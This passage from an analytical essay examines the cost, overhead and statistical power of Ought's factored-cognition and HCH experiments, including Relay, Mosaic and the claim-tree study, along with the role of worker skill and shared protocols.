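Multiplying by b gives bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1). If we subtract N from this, every term cancels except b^(d+1) and the 1 at the start of N, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1. Therefore

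N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

If each worker asks three subquestions and each node takes ten minutes, a tree of depth 2 has 13 nodes and takes a little over two hours of work. A tree of depth 5 has 364 nodes and takes 61 hours. A tree of depth 10 has 88,573 nodes and takes about 14,800 hours, which is eight years of full-time work for one person. Two thirds of these nodes are on the bottom level.

At $15 an hour, the depth-10 tree would cost about $221,000. In 2018, Ought reported a grant of $225,000 for two years of work on factored cognition, so answering a single question with this tree would have used nearly all of it.

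The number of nodes also depends heavily on the branching factor. With two subquestions per worker instead of three, a tree of depth 10 needs only 2,047 nodes, or 341 hours. With ten, it needs 11.1 billion nodes. In the comments on his post, Christiano tried to guess what a tree of that size could do, with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thinking each. It would take more than one day's work from every person alive.

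### What repeating the work adds

These figures assume that one person does each piece of work once. Ensembling, which Ought planned to use to guard against careless mistakes, raises them by an amount that depends on what gets repeated.

If k people do the work at each node, and everyone on the next level up sees the same combined reply, the cost is k times N. The alternative is to repeat whole subtrees. Three people then answer the top question separately, and each of them sends every subquestion to three more people, who each build a tree of their own. With three subquestions each, every worker now has nine people directly below her instead of three. The number of pieces of work becomes

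k × ((kb)^(d+1) − 1)/(kb − 1).

The table gives hours of work for three subquestions, ten minutes per node and three repeats.

| Depth | Nodes without repeats | Hours without repeats | Hours, nodes repeated | Hours, subtrees repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.7 | 20 | 410 |
| 5 | 364 | 61 | 182 | 33,200 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 14,800 | 44,300 | 2 billion |

By October 2019, Ought's participants were putting in a little over 150 hours a week. At that rate, they could have finished two depth-5 trees without repeats each week. A tree with repeated nodes would have taken more than a week, and one with repeated subtrees more than four years.

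Repeating only the nodes protects against fewer errors than repeating whole subtrees. If one of three people makes a mistake when combining the answers to the subquestions, the other two can outvote her. But if one of those answers is false, all three receive it, and if the subquestions were badly chosen, all three have to work from them. Repeating the subtrees gives each person a chance to find better subquestions. Repeating only the nodes also requires some way to choose one set of subquestions, and there is no obvious majority when three people have written three different lists.

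The claim trees avoided this problem because an expert had already written out the steps. Ought (2020) collected 1,552 judgements on 207 steps in 49 trees of depth 2, or 7.5 per step and about 32 per tree. An average tree had one step at the top and 3.2 subclaims. If each subclaim had 3.2 subclaims of its own, and so on down to the depth of 5 that Ought hoped to reach, a tree would have about 150 steps. Judging 49 such trees at 7.5 judgements per step would take around 56,000 judgements, 36 times as many. The experts would also have to write all those steps and find rebuttals to them.

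### Two months without an answer

Real trees can take more work per question than the formula allows. One tree in Ought's 2019 game with an honest and a malicious expert ran for over two months without producing an answer to the top-level question. Participants asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked on 195 assignments. Ought called this an extreme example.

Counting the top question, that is 4.5 assignments per question, whereas the formula counts one. The game's rules probably account for much of the difference, since each question needed answers from two experts and a decision from a judge, and a judge who asked something had to wait for the replies before deciding. The tree also need not have been deep. Judges could ask up to six questions, so two full levels would have been enough (6 + 36 = 42).

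Waiting probably explains the two months better than labour does. If each assignment took ten minutes, the whole tree took about 33 hours of work, less than a quarter of what participants later put in each week. But a judge who asks one question at a time can't ask the next until the whole subtree under the first has finished. If everyone works this way, only one person in the tree is busy at any time, and the elapsed time grows as fast as the number of nodes. If everyone asks all their questions at once, the subtrees can run in parallel, and a depth-10 tree needs only ten steps down and ten back up. But then no one can use the first answer to decide what to ask next, which is often how people solve a problem.

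### Is the tree wasteful, or is the job just large?

Whether a large tree is inefficient depends on how long one capable person would need for the same task. If that person would need 5,000 hours, a depth-10 tree that takes 14,800 hours has an overhead factor of about three. That may well be worthwhile when nobody has 5,000 hours, or when each available worker has only ten minutes. If the same tree answers a question that one person could answer in an afternoon, the overhead factor is in the thousands.

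Ought gave one rough figure from the Mosaic sessions. Reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition. Comparing the low ends of the two ranges, or the high ends, gives an overhead factor of at least 12. It isn't clear whether the hours are labour or clock time. One session had five questions, and sessions had seven to ten people, which works out to an average of 1.4 to 2 people per question. If the hours are clock time, the factor of 12 would therefore rise to somewhere between 17 and 24.

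Much of this probably comes from reading and writing. A participant has 90 seconds per workspace to read the question, decide what to ask, and explain it to someone who can't see the passage or the original question. Somebody then has to read the replies. A person working alone has to understand the passage, but doesn't have to keep explaining it to other people.

The factor matters for HCH because it can compound with depth. Suppose splitting a question always duplicates some work, so that the subquestions together take c times as long as the question itself would have. After d levels, the work at the bottom is c^d times the original. If c is 1.2, the factor is 2.5 at depth 5 and 6.2 at depth 10. If c is 1.5, it is 7.6 at depth 5 and 58 at depth 10.

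The factor of 12 could stay about the same or grow greatly in deeper trees, depending on what caused it. Suppose the reading trees had three levels. If most of the overhead was a fixed proportion of each worker's time, the factor might still be about 12 at depth 10. If all of it came from duplicated work that compounds at every level, the factor would be nearly 4,000. A single figure from one-hour sessions can't distinguish these cases, but an experimenter could start to do so by giving the same questions to trees of two different depths, with the same total amount of work at the bottom, and timing both.

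### What splitting costs under controlled conditions

Researchers outside alignment have more carefully measured the overhead of splitting a task, although their tasks were much easier. In *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015), 110 people recruited online each did one task both whole and in pieces. Of these, 42 added up the ten prices on a receipt, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, and 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables.

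In the split version of the receipt task, a participant saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. In the sorting task, she compared two lines at a time, and software used her choices to put all seven in order. The audio came in five short clips, cut where the speaker paused.

Splitting made the work slower overall but more accurate. For the receipts, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the extra time, about 42 seconds in the text and 19 seconds in the statistical model, on top of 55 seconds for the unsplit task. The overhead factor is therefore about 1.8 or 1.3. In the same model, the share of wrong totals fell from roughly 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Splitting also reduced errors in the other two tasks, and transcription did not take significantly longer. Cheng and colleagues suspected that people were already splitting the audio, since the typical participant started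 or stopped the recording several times even when it came as one clip.

On average, 77 per cent of participants found the pieces easier than the whole task. There was also weak evidence that interruptions slowed people down less when the task was in pieces. This is encouraging for any scheme built on short sessions, because it suggests that small steps can help people even when they have enough time.

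But the study leaves out most of the extra work that Mosaic required. One person did all the pieces, so nobody had to explain anything to a stranger. The researchers also supplied the split, which is easy to find for adding up a receipt. The factor of 1.3 to 1.8 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast for a tree. Nobody was given the extra time to check a whole receipt again, either, which might have removed just as many errors. Receipts are short enough that a person could nearly add one up twice in the time the split version took.

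A study of programmers gets closer to a tree because people pass pieces of the work to each other. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, asked 28 developers to write parts of a small online-shopping service in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone on ordinary programming tasks, and the rest worked in groups of seven on very small tasks, such as adding one behaviour to a function and testing it. Developers in the groups got a description of the function and didn't need to know the rest of the program.

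A group of seven produced 5.76 times as much per session as one developer working alone, and each developer's productivity fell by a factor of 1.3. This overhead is far smaller than Mosaic's, even though it includes the time developers spent reviewing each other's contributions. A panel of experienced programmers found no significant difference in the quality of the code.

However, Aghayi and LaToza did not count the effort of preparing the work for splitting. They also had only two groups of seven developers, so the figures depend heavily on who was in each group. Still, the result suggests that working in short pieces and on strangers' code doesn't have to multiply the work by 12. When someone has designed the pieces well, the extra work can be quite small, and much of the extra work in an HCH experiment may come from having the workers do that design themselves, a few minutes at a time.

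Even with this preparation, developers in the groups took an average of 44 minutes to submit their first contribution, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone, while relay players had ten minutes.

### How much effort did each relay problem get?

Relay chains spent an average of 70 minutes on problems that would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. If the overhead factor was only 2, an average chain did the equivalent of 35 minutes of solo work. If the problems were spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes, nearly four fifths of them would have needed more than that. With a factor of 3, the average chain did the equivalent of about 23 minutes of solo work, barely enough for the easiest problems, and with Mosaic's factor of 12 it did less than six.

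Players solved four of the 40 problems. If every chain had been the same length and every player capable, an overhead factor between 2 and 3 would have been enough to produce about that result, even if the other 36 problems could be split.

The chains varied widely in length, though. One chain accounts for 41 of Ought's 281 turns, while the fifteen shortest had at most four turns each. The other 24 problems averaged between 75 and 94 minutes, somewhat more than the overall average. Some of the short chains may have succeeded, since play stopped when someone found the answer. But only four chains succeeded in total, so at least eleven of the fifteen ended without an answer after 40 minutes or less.

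Lack of time is a good explanation for those eleven, but not for the chain of 41, which had more than four times as long as one person should have needed for even the slowest problem.

### Shortcuts, and what each one assumes

A full tree of any great depth needs too many people, so experimenters have looked for ways to leave most of it out. Ought used oracles, who each stand in for a whole subtree. Suppose every worker asks three subquestions, and oracles answer two of them. Each level below the top then has one ordinary worker and two oracles, so a tree of depth d needs 1 + 3d people. At depth 10 that is 31 people instead of 88,573.

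In return, the experimenter has to assume that the missing subtrees would have answered as well as the oracle. Even when people could clearly have answered a subquestion by splitting it further, the oracle's background knowledge can hide a fault in the tree above. In the car example, Hugh forgot to mention that the garage had fitted a new clutch, so his copy included £600 for another one. An oracle who knew the car's whole history would have left the clutch out. Hugh would then have given the right advice, and the experimenter would not have learned that his question had omitted an important fact.

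One way to check the oracles' answers is to pick some of their subquestions at random, build the real subtrees, and compare the results. Ought considered a harsher test, in which an adversary chooses which subtrees to expand and wins by finding one where decomposition fails. This is also more demanding than letting the experimenter choose, as long as the adversary is good at guessing where decomposition will fail. Ought noted that this setup is already close to factored evaluation.

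Factored evaluation has its own shortcut, a variant called Most Interesting Branch in which the two experts argue about a single path. Suppose they agree on the price of used cars and of suspension repairs, but one says Hugh's car will need a clutch and the other says it won't. The judges need to look only at the clutch. Each level then adds only one judge who has to reach a decision, whereas in a full tree with three or six subquestions per judge, each level has three or six times as many judges as the one above.

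The method assumes that looking at the other branches wouldn't have changed the verdict. This is reasonable if both experts understand the whole tree and the honest one can steer towards the place where the lie is easiest to see. But the liar would rather argue about something judges tend to get wrong, so the verdict may depend on which expert is better at choosing the branch. The method is also hard to apply to HCH itself. A judge can reject an argument because of one bad step, but Hugh needs the prices of both the clutch and the replacement car before he can add anything up, and he has no experts to tell him which parts he can skip.

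Hugh can skip some work by asking for answers only when he needs them, which Ought calls lazy evaluation. Repairing the gearbox costs £1,000 and replacing the car costs £1,500. Once he learns that the clutch will cost another £600, he can stop asking about repairs, because no price for the suspension could make keeping the car cheaper. This assumes only that the suspension price can't be negative, which is an unusually safe assumption. If the question were whether a contract is fair, he would find it much harder to know that an unread clause didn't matter.

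Caching saves work when the same question comes up repeatedly, because the software stores each worker's response and reuses it whenever it meets the same input. Pointers let one stored response cover many different inputs. To find the length of a list, for example, a worker can ask for the length of everything after the first item and add one. She doesn't need to open the pointers to see what is on the list, so her response works for every list that isn't empty. With a second stored response, zero for an empty list, the software can find the length of a list of a million items.

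Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this idea on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He built a question-answering program called Affable that stored what people did. After people had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate every other expression without them, so almost none of the tree needed human work. But the lambda calculus already has a complete set of rules, and nobody doubted that people could carry them out in small steps. Two SAT passages are unlikely to produce many subquestions that match word for word.

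Caching assumes that anyone asked a repeated question would give the stored answer. In HCH this is true by definition, because M(q) is a single answer for each question q. Real workers may answer the same question differently. Reusing one answer also copies any mistake in it to every place the question appears, so the experimenter loses some of the protection that ensembling was meant to provide.

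A trained model can go further by answering questions that are similar but not identical to earlier ones. In 2019, Ought tried to get GPT-2, an early language model, to split up estimation questions such as how many cells are in a tiny frog. A good first step is to ask for the volumes of the frog and a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time. Current models are far more capable, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

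The bigger difficulty with using models this way is that the experimenter has to assume their answers are close to those the missing workers would have given. A model that supplies the frog's volume from memory may do better than a worker with ten minutes and no reference books, or it may make mistakes that no worker would. Iterated amplification relies on a similar assumption at every round, when a trained model replaces all the levels below Hugh. This lets it avoid the growth in the node count.

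## What can so few problems and participants show?

Large trees cost so much that experiments so far have included few of them. Relay had 40 problems, and the claim-tree study had 51 trees, two of which Ought left out of its main analysis. With samples this small, luck in the choice of problems and participants can easily shift a score by ten percentage points.

### Four relay problems out of forty

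If relay teams could solve 20 per cent of such puzzles in the long run, an experimenter who tried 40 would expect eight successes, but would get four or fewer about one time in 13. Relay's four successes are therefore compatible with a true rate of 20 per cent. If the true rate were 30 per cent, she would get four or fewer only about once in 400 tries, so the true rate is probably lower. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

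The usual confidence level is 95 per cent, which describes the method and not any single interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers kept running valid experiments and calculated a 95 per cent interval from each, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value.

For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among others. If a team solves a share p of n problems, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

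[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For Relay, p is 0.1 and n is 40. This gives 0.135 ± 0.095, or roughly 4 to 23 per cent.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1 to 19 per cent. If the players solve nothing, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if 40 failures proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 40 runs from 0 to 9 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues tried the textbook formula on simulated data with a known true rate. Even with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained that rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

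All of this assumes that the 40 problems were a random sample from some larger set, and they weren't. The chains also varied in length from a few turns to 41, and a small group of players did much of the work. The range of 4 to 23 per cent accounts only for chance variation in which problems were picked. An experimenter who chose easier puzzles, or let every chain run for three hours, might see half of them solved without contradicting Relay. To estimate a success rate for Project Euler as a whole, she would have to pick puzzles from the site at random and give each one the same number of turns.

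### Was depth 2 better than depth 1?

The same formula gives these intervals for the accuracy of the claim trees.

| | Right verdicts | Accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 28 of 51 | 55% | 41% to 68% |
| Depth 1 | 33 of 51 | 65% | 51% to 76% |
| Depth 2 | 34 of 49 | 69% | 55% to 80% |

The totals differ because the counts Ought published for depths 0 and 1 seem to include the two trees it left out at depth 2. One of these must be for a true claim and the other for a false claim. Without them, depth 1 would have 31, 32 or 33 correct verdicts out of 49, so depth 2 leads by one to three trees.

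Some of the other scores depend on even fewer cases. Precision at depth 2 was 0.91 because ten of the eleven claims the trees accepted were true. The interval for ten out of eleven runs from 62 to 98 per cent.

A difference this small could still be real, so it is worth asking how many trees an experimenter would need to detect it. Suppose she evaluates separate sets of trees at the two depths. She wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 65 and 69 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of trees at each depth is then

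n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.04².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The answer is about 2,200 trees at each depth. (The unrounded scores differ by 4.7 points, which would lower the answer to about 1,600.) Ought collected about 32 judgements per tree at depth 2, so 2,200 trees would take about 70,000 judgements at that depth alone. With 50 trees at each depth, she could expect to detect an improvement from 65 per cent to about 88 per cent, but nothing much smaller.

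She can do better by evaluating the same trees at both depths. Some claims are easy at any depth and others are hard at any depth, and these cancel out when she compares the two verdicts on each tree. Only the trees that one depth gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If they make up a share s of all trees, the number she needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − 0.04²) / 0.04².

This is a special case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for comparing two language models on the same questions.

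| Share of trees that only one depth gets right | Trees needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 480 |
| 20% | about 970 |
| 30% | about 1,460 |
| 44% (the two verdicts are unrelated) | about 2,170 |

The experimenter won't know s in advance. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, start with the number of patients needed if the tests disagreed as rarely as possible. They then count how often the tests disagree, without looking at which one is doing better, and adjust the target. For the claim trees, this would mean starting with about 190.

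Ought evaluated the same trees at both depths, so it could have made the paired comparison, but 49 trees are too few even for that. Suppose only depth 2 is right on six trees and only depth 1 is right on four. If the two depths were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 75 per cent of the time. With ten trees on which only one depth is right, the split would have to be at least 9 to 1 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

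Another option is to look for a bigger difference. If depth-5 trees reached 85 per cent accuracy, about 70 trees at each depth would distinguish them from depth-1 trees, even without pairing. But a depth-5 tree would have about 150 steps, and at 7.5 judgements per step, 70 such trees would need nearly 79,000 judgements. That is only slightly fewer than the 85,000 or so needed to detect the small difference between depths 1 and 2 with separate sets of trees.

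### Why 2,722 judgements are not 2,722 observations

Counting the claim-tree study's 2,722 judgements instead of its 49 trees overstates how much evidence it provides, because many of the judgements are about the same step. A misleading quotation may mislead everyone who sees it, so the seventh person to rate that step adds less information than the first. Steps in the same tree also depend on the same review and the same expert's understanding of it.

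If each group has m judgements and the correlation between two judgements in the same group is r, then N judgements are worth about N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. At depth 2 there were 1,552 judgements, or about 32 per tree. If r were 0.1, they would be worth about 380 independent judgements, and if r were 0.3, about 150. (Ought didn't report r.)

This effect can be large in real tests. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test for language models that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance. The questions therefore gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would.

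When measuring accuracy, the sample size is the number of verdicts, and each tree gives only one. Extra judgements can make that verdict less noisy, but they can't show how the method would do on a different claim. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Six answers reduce it by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds without new questions.

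The intervals for the claim trees treat each tree as one observation, but they don't account for two kinds of grouping. One is by the person who wrote the claims. If seven employees had each written seven trees, and verdicts on the same writer's trees had a correlation of 0.1, the 49 trees would give about as much information as 31 independent trees. The interval for depth 2 would then widen to between 52 and 83 per cent.

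The other comes from the judges, many of whom rated steps in several trees. If the same few people rate everything, adding trees won't show how other people would have rated them. Researchers who use AI models as judges face the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that adding test items can't remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors which ignored such variation were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than they should have been.

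Shared mistakes also weaken ensembling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Ought's participants, but they clearly shared some mistakes. In its error analysis, Ought passed a step only if the 25th percentile of its ratings was above 50. Nine false claims still passed, even though this rule requires roughly three quarters of the raters to find a step more likely true than not.

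An experimenter can handle grouped data by resampling whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions that each come in several paraphrases. For the claim trees, she would draw 49 trees at random from the 49, allowing repeats and keeping each tree's judgements together, and then recalculate the accuracy. Doing this thousands of times would show how much the accuracy varies. But Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from resampling are also too narrow in small samples, so this method doesn't make up for having few trees.

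### Settings chosen to fit the same trees

The scores for the claim trees also depend on how Ought combined the ratings. It reported these results at depth 2 for four pairs of settings, all using the same judgements.

| Percentile of ratings | Threshold to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
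| 50th | 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Accuracy ranges from 0.55 to 0.69, a difference of seven trees, while the difference between depths 1 and 2 is one to three trees. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but found that participants disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, so the average rating was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim was false. This may be why the best rule relied on the most suspicious rater.

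The 1st percentile of a handful of ratings is almost exactly the lowest one, so the rule gets stricter as more people rate a step. Suppose each rater has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly scoring a good step below the threshold. The step then passes about 66 per cent of the time with four raters and about 35 per cent of the time with ten. Some of Ought's steps had four ratings and others had more, so equally good steps had different chances of passing.

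Ought chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data. If each can be any whole number from 1 to 99, there are nearly 10,000 combinations, and some will fit these particular trees by chance. At depth 0, for example, the raters saw only the root claim, and their median rating was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike. The fitted rule still had a precision of 1.00, because it accepted just two claims and both were true. Two claims picked at random would both be true nearly a quarter of the time.

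A study of a depression questionnaire gives an idea of how much this kind of fitting can inflate a score. Doctors count a patient as possibly depressed if the patient's total reaches some cutoff. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) treated 44,503 real participants as a whole population and drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from it. They picked the cutoff that worked best in each sample, and these cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21. On average, the samples overstated by 6.4 percentage points the share of depressed people that the questionnaire catches.

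The overstatement fell to 4.9 points in samples of 200 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When Levis and colleagues used one cutoff fixed in advance, it almost disappeared at every sample size. A sample of 200 contained about 20 people with depression, which is close to Ought's 24 true claims. An overstatement of 4.9 points would equal about one of those claims. But Ought fitted two numbers instead of one, to a very different kind of data, so the overstatement in its results could be larger or smaller. Ought also fitted the settings for depth 1, so some of the overstatement may cancel out when we compare the depths.

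The remedy is to choose the settings on one group of trees and measure accuracy on another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly recommends tuning AI judges on data separate from the items that people label to check them. With only 49 trees, both groups would be small. If an experimenter held out 25 and the method got 17 of them right, the interval for its accuracy would run from 48 to 83 per cent. She could instead set aside one tree at a time, choose the settings on the other 48, and use them to judge the tree she set aside. After 49 rounds, every tree would have a verdict from settings that it did not influence. Ought published its full dataset, so anyone could still do this.

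It would be better to write down everything about a new experiment beforehand, including the percentile, the threshold, the number of ratings per step, the main measure of success and the rules for excluding ratings. Ought recommended this itself. It had set a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but its experiment differed so much from that work that the threshold wasn't useful. It also changed the instructions to judges slightly during data collection, though it didn't think this affected the results much. Confidence intervals are calculated as if nobody picked an analysis because of its result, so the interval of 55 to 80 per cent for depth 2 is probably somewhat too high.

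A simple check would be to shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the claims at random, then repeat the whole search for good settings. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the fitting. If the search often reached 69 per cent on shuffled labels, Ought's result would be very weak evidence that its settings can distinguish true claims from false ones.

### What 49 trees are enough for

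Even a small experiment has a good chance of revealing common faults. If a fault affects one tree in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once in 49 random trees is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92 per cent. For a fault that affects one tree in 100, the chance is only 39 per cent.

Ought reviewed each of its errors, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. In eight of the nine false claims that got through, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also had steps that were too complex. Of the twelve true claims that failed, six depended on evidence too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree. Experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing evidence contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

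One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Read alone, these words could refer to teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review (one of the activists is a college graduate, for instance), so the second expert couldn't fit it into a 200-character quotation. Ought suggested letting that expert make claims as well as quote from the text. This one case shows that the fault exists and suggests a fix worth trying, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur with other texts.

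A single success can also be informative if it is unlikely to be luck. The answer to a Project Euler puzzle is usually a number that nobody would guess. The three players who finished Prize Strings therefore showed that people can solve at least one such puzzle by passing on notes and code every ten minutes. They didn't show that the relay could solve anything one person couldn't, since three turns take only half an hour. One correct verdict from a claim tree is much weaker evidence, because a coin toss would be right about half the time.

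## How much of a result is due to the workers' skill and training?

A bigger sample makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show whether the score comes from dividing the work or from the people who did it. A worker in a tree has to be able to do the kind of task involved, or at least the piece that reaches her. She also has to split what she can't finish and explain it to someone who has seen none of it. And she has to follow the same rules as everyone else, or the others will misread her questions and answers. A tree can fail if its workers lack any one of these abilities. If relay players fail because they can't program, for example, we learn very little about whether programming can be split up.

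### Could the players have solved it alone?

Ought noted that some relay players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, but nobody rigorously compared the relays with solo work. We therefore can't say how many of the 36 failures a solo test would have predicted.

Strong players cause the opposite problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of HCH, passed on one participant's recollection that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that someone, usually the same person, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The story is second-hand, and it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players built on each other's work. But if it is true of the other three solved puzzles, the relay just passed each puzzle around until it reached someone good enough to solve it alone. An experimenter could check this by comparing the program that gave the right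 answer with the code the last player inherited.

### Learning to write for the next player

A good relay player makes a small contribution that leaves the next player in a better position, rather than trying to get as far as possible with the puzzle. Ought noticed that people tended to need several attempts to learn this. But players averaged fewer than three attempts each, and the typical player made even fewer, because a small group made many of the attempts. Many people probably stopped playing before they had learned to play well.

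The player who described opening ten pages of notes compared the relay to returning to their own project after a break. If they left no clear next step in their old notes, they have to work out what they did before, which takes time and effort. A clear next step in the relay, such as the fast test for prime numbers, spared this player that effort. How much a player achieved in a turn therefore depended partly on how well somebody else had written the notes.

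Players invented some useful habits. They labelled notes with square brackets and struck through old ones, so that later players could see what to skip. On a puzzle called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some spent their turns tidying the notes and writing down next steps. In at least one document, players proposed devoting some turns entirely to organising information. Ought also found it helpful to restate the problem in simpler terms and to write tests for each part of a solution, but didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

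Goldhaber, who ran the games, later recommended deciding first what each piece of work should return to the person who asked for it. A player told to "look into the prime numbers" has to guess what would be useful. If she is told instead to "write a function that takes a whole number and returns true if it is prime", she has a task she can finish, and the player after her knows what to expect.

### Following the same rules

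In Mosaic, participants disagreed about whether to use up their time budgets. Suppose a worker gives two minutes to a subquestion that needs one, expecting to get the other minute back. If the person answering it thinks she should use all her time, she spends the extra minute checking her answer, which leaves the first worker too little time to combine the replies. Either rule would work if both workers followed it. Participants collected proposed rules in a shared document, but Ought said that they did not yet consistently endorse and follow them.

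Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, confirmed in 2019 that its small-scale experiments had so far used people who knew the research background, including how amplification works and what problem it is meant to solve. Even with this background, the participants hadn't settled on common rules after seven one-hour sessions.

A convention helps only when both the writer and the reader know it. If 80 per cent of relay players know what a struck-through note means, both people in a handover know it 64 per cent of the time, and all seven players in a chain know it only 21 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent know it, the figure for the whole chain rises to 70 per cent. A little more training for each person can therefore make a large difference to the group.

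Ought eventually wanted mostly the same people to keep working on Mosaic, so that they could become expert at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. It also moved Relay to fixed teams, partly because players couldn't be confident that strangers' code was free of bugs.

### Practice didn't produce a good strategy

The 2019 game gave participants far more practice. Ought expected that if it set the rules and gave people feedback, good strategies for asking questions would emerge as more people tried to win. Some interesting tactics did emerge, but many were specific to the game's rules and to *Pitchfork* album reviews. For instance, a judge might learn that the last paragraph of a review usually gives the verdict, which would not help with other kinds of text, such as a contract.

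Ought concluded that devising strategies takes a few people concentrating on it, and that a background in probability and logic helps. It thought several of the existing strategies could lead to better ones, though none seemed sufficient alone. In one, by Christiano and Ought researcher William Saunders, the judge always asks the experts what procedure she should use to choose between their answers, then carries it out. In another, both experts start by setting out a complete argument in a standard format, and the judges check the two arguments. Both strategies leave less of the splitting to the judge than she would otherwise have, and the claim trees left her none.

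These months of play are decent evidence that practice alone doesn't teach players to design general strategies. They are much weaker evidence about whether the players could carry out a good strategy someone else designed. HCH might need only the ability to carry out a strategy, since Hugh can study a manual before he answers anything.

Even with the splitting done for them, the claim-tree judges still made mistakes that training might reduce. Ought suggested more practice and feedback, better instructions, and specific training in figurative language. The judges also disagreed widely, which suggested that the task wasn't clear enough to them, so Ought considered starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. It hadn't tried these remedies, so nobody knows how much they would help.

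Training the experts could instead lower the score by making them better at defending false claims. Ought warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. Judges would then find false claims easier to reject, but only because the experts argued for them poorly.

### A pool of strangers and a tree of copies

Hugh's copies all know his abbreviations, how careful he usually is, and which rules he has decided to follow. He only has to learn those rules once.

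Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument about trees of AI models. If a single model does the work at every node, preparing a sophisticated protocol for it takes the same effort however large the tree is. In a human organisation, the effort grows with the number of people. The same effort therefore allows a much more elaborate protocol when the workers are copies. If a good protocol took 20 hours to learn, teaching it to all 98 relay players would take 1,960 hours, about 40 times as long as they spent playing. Hugh would need only 20 hours of training, even if the tree had a billion copies of him.

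Shah suspected, without much confidence, that relay players could have done much better with a protocol designed in advance. Wentworth, who disagrees with him about most of the case for HCH, accepted the point about cost. He added that if HCH depends on this advantage, testing it on humans now should be a high priority.

The argument is about the effort of teaching a protocol, but someone still has to find one worth teaching. Ought spent months looking without finding a strategy that it considered sufficient. Copying the workers doesn't make the search easier, but it may make a long search worthwhile.

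Assigning workers at random from a pool also produces scores that don't correspond to any one worker's HCH. Suppose a tree has 13 nodes, and a wrong answer at any of them spoils the result. Nine workers in ten get a node right 99 per cent of the time, and the other gets it right 60 per cent of the time. If software assigns the nodes at random, the average node is right 95.1 per cent of the time, and the tree succeeds about 52 per cent of the time (0.951¹³). A tree of copies of a good worker would succeed 88 per cent of the time, while a tree of copies of the weak worker would almost never succeed.

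One disadvantage of copies is that they all have the same gaps in their knowledge. When Hugh forgot to mention his car's new clutch, a stranger who had worked in a garage might have asked about recent repairs, but a copy of Hugh knows only as much about cars as Hugh does. If Wentworth's informant was right about Relay, the pool succeeded partly because it contained one unusually good player. A tree of copies of an average player would have no such player.

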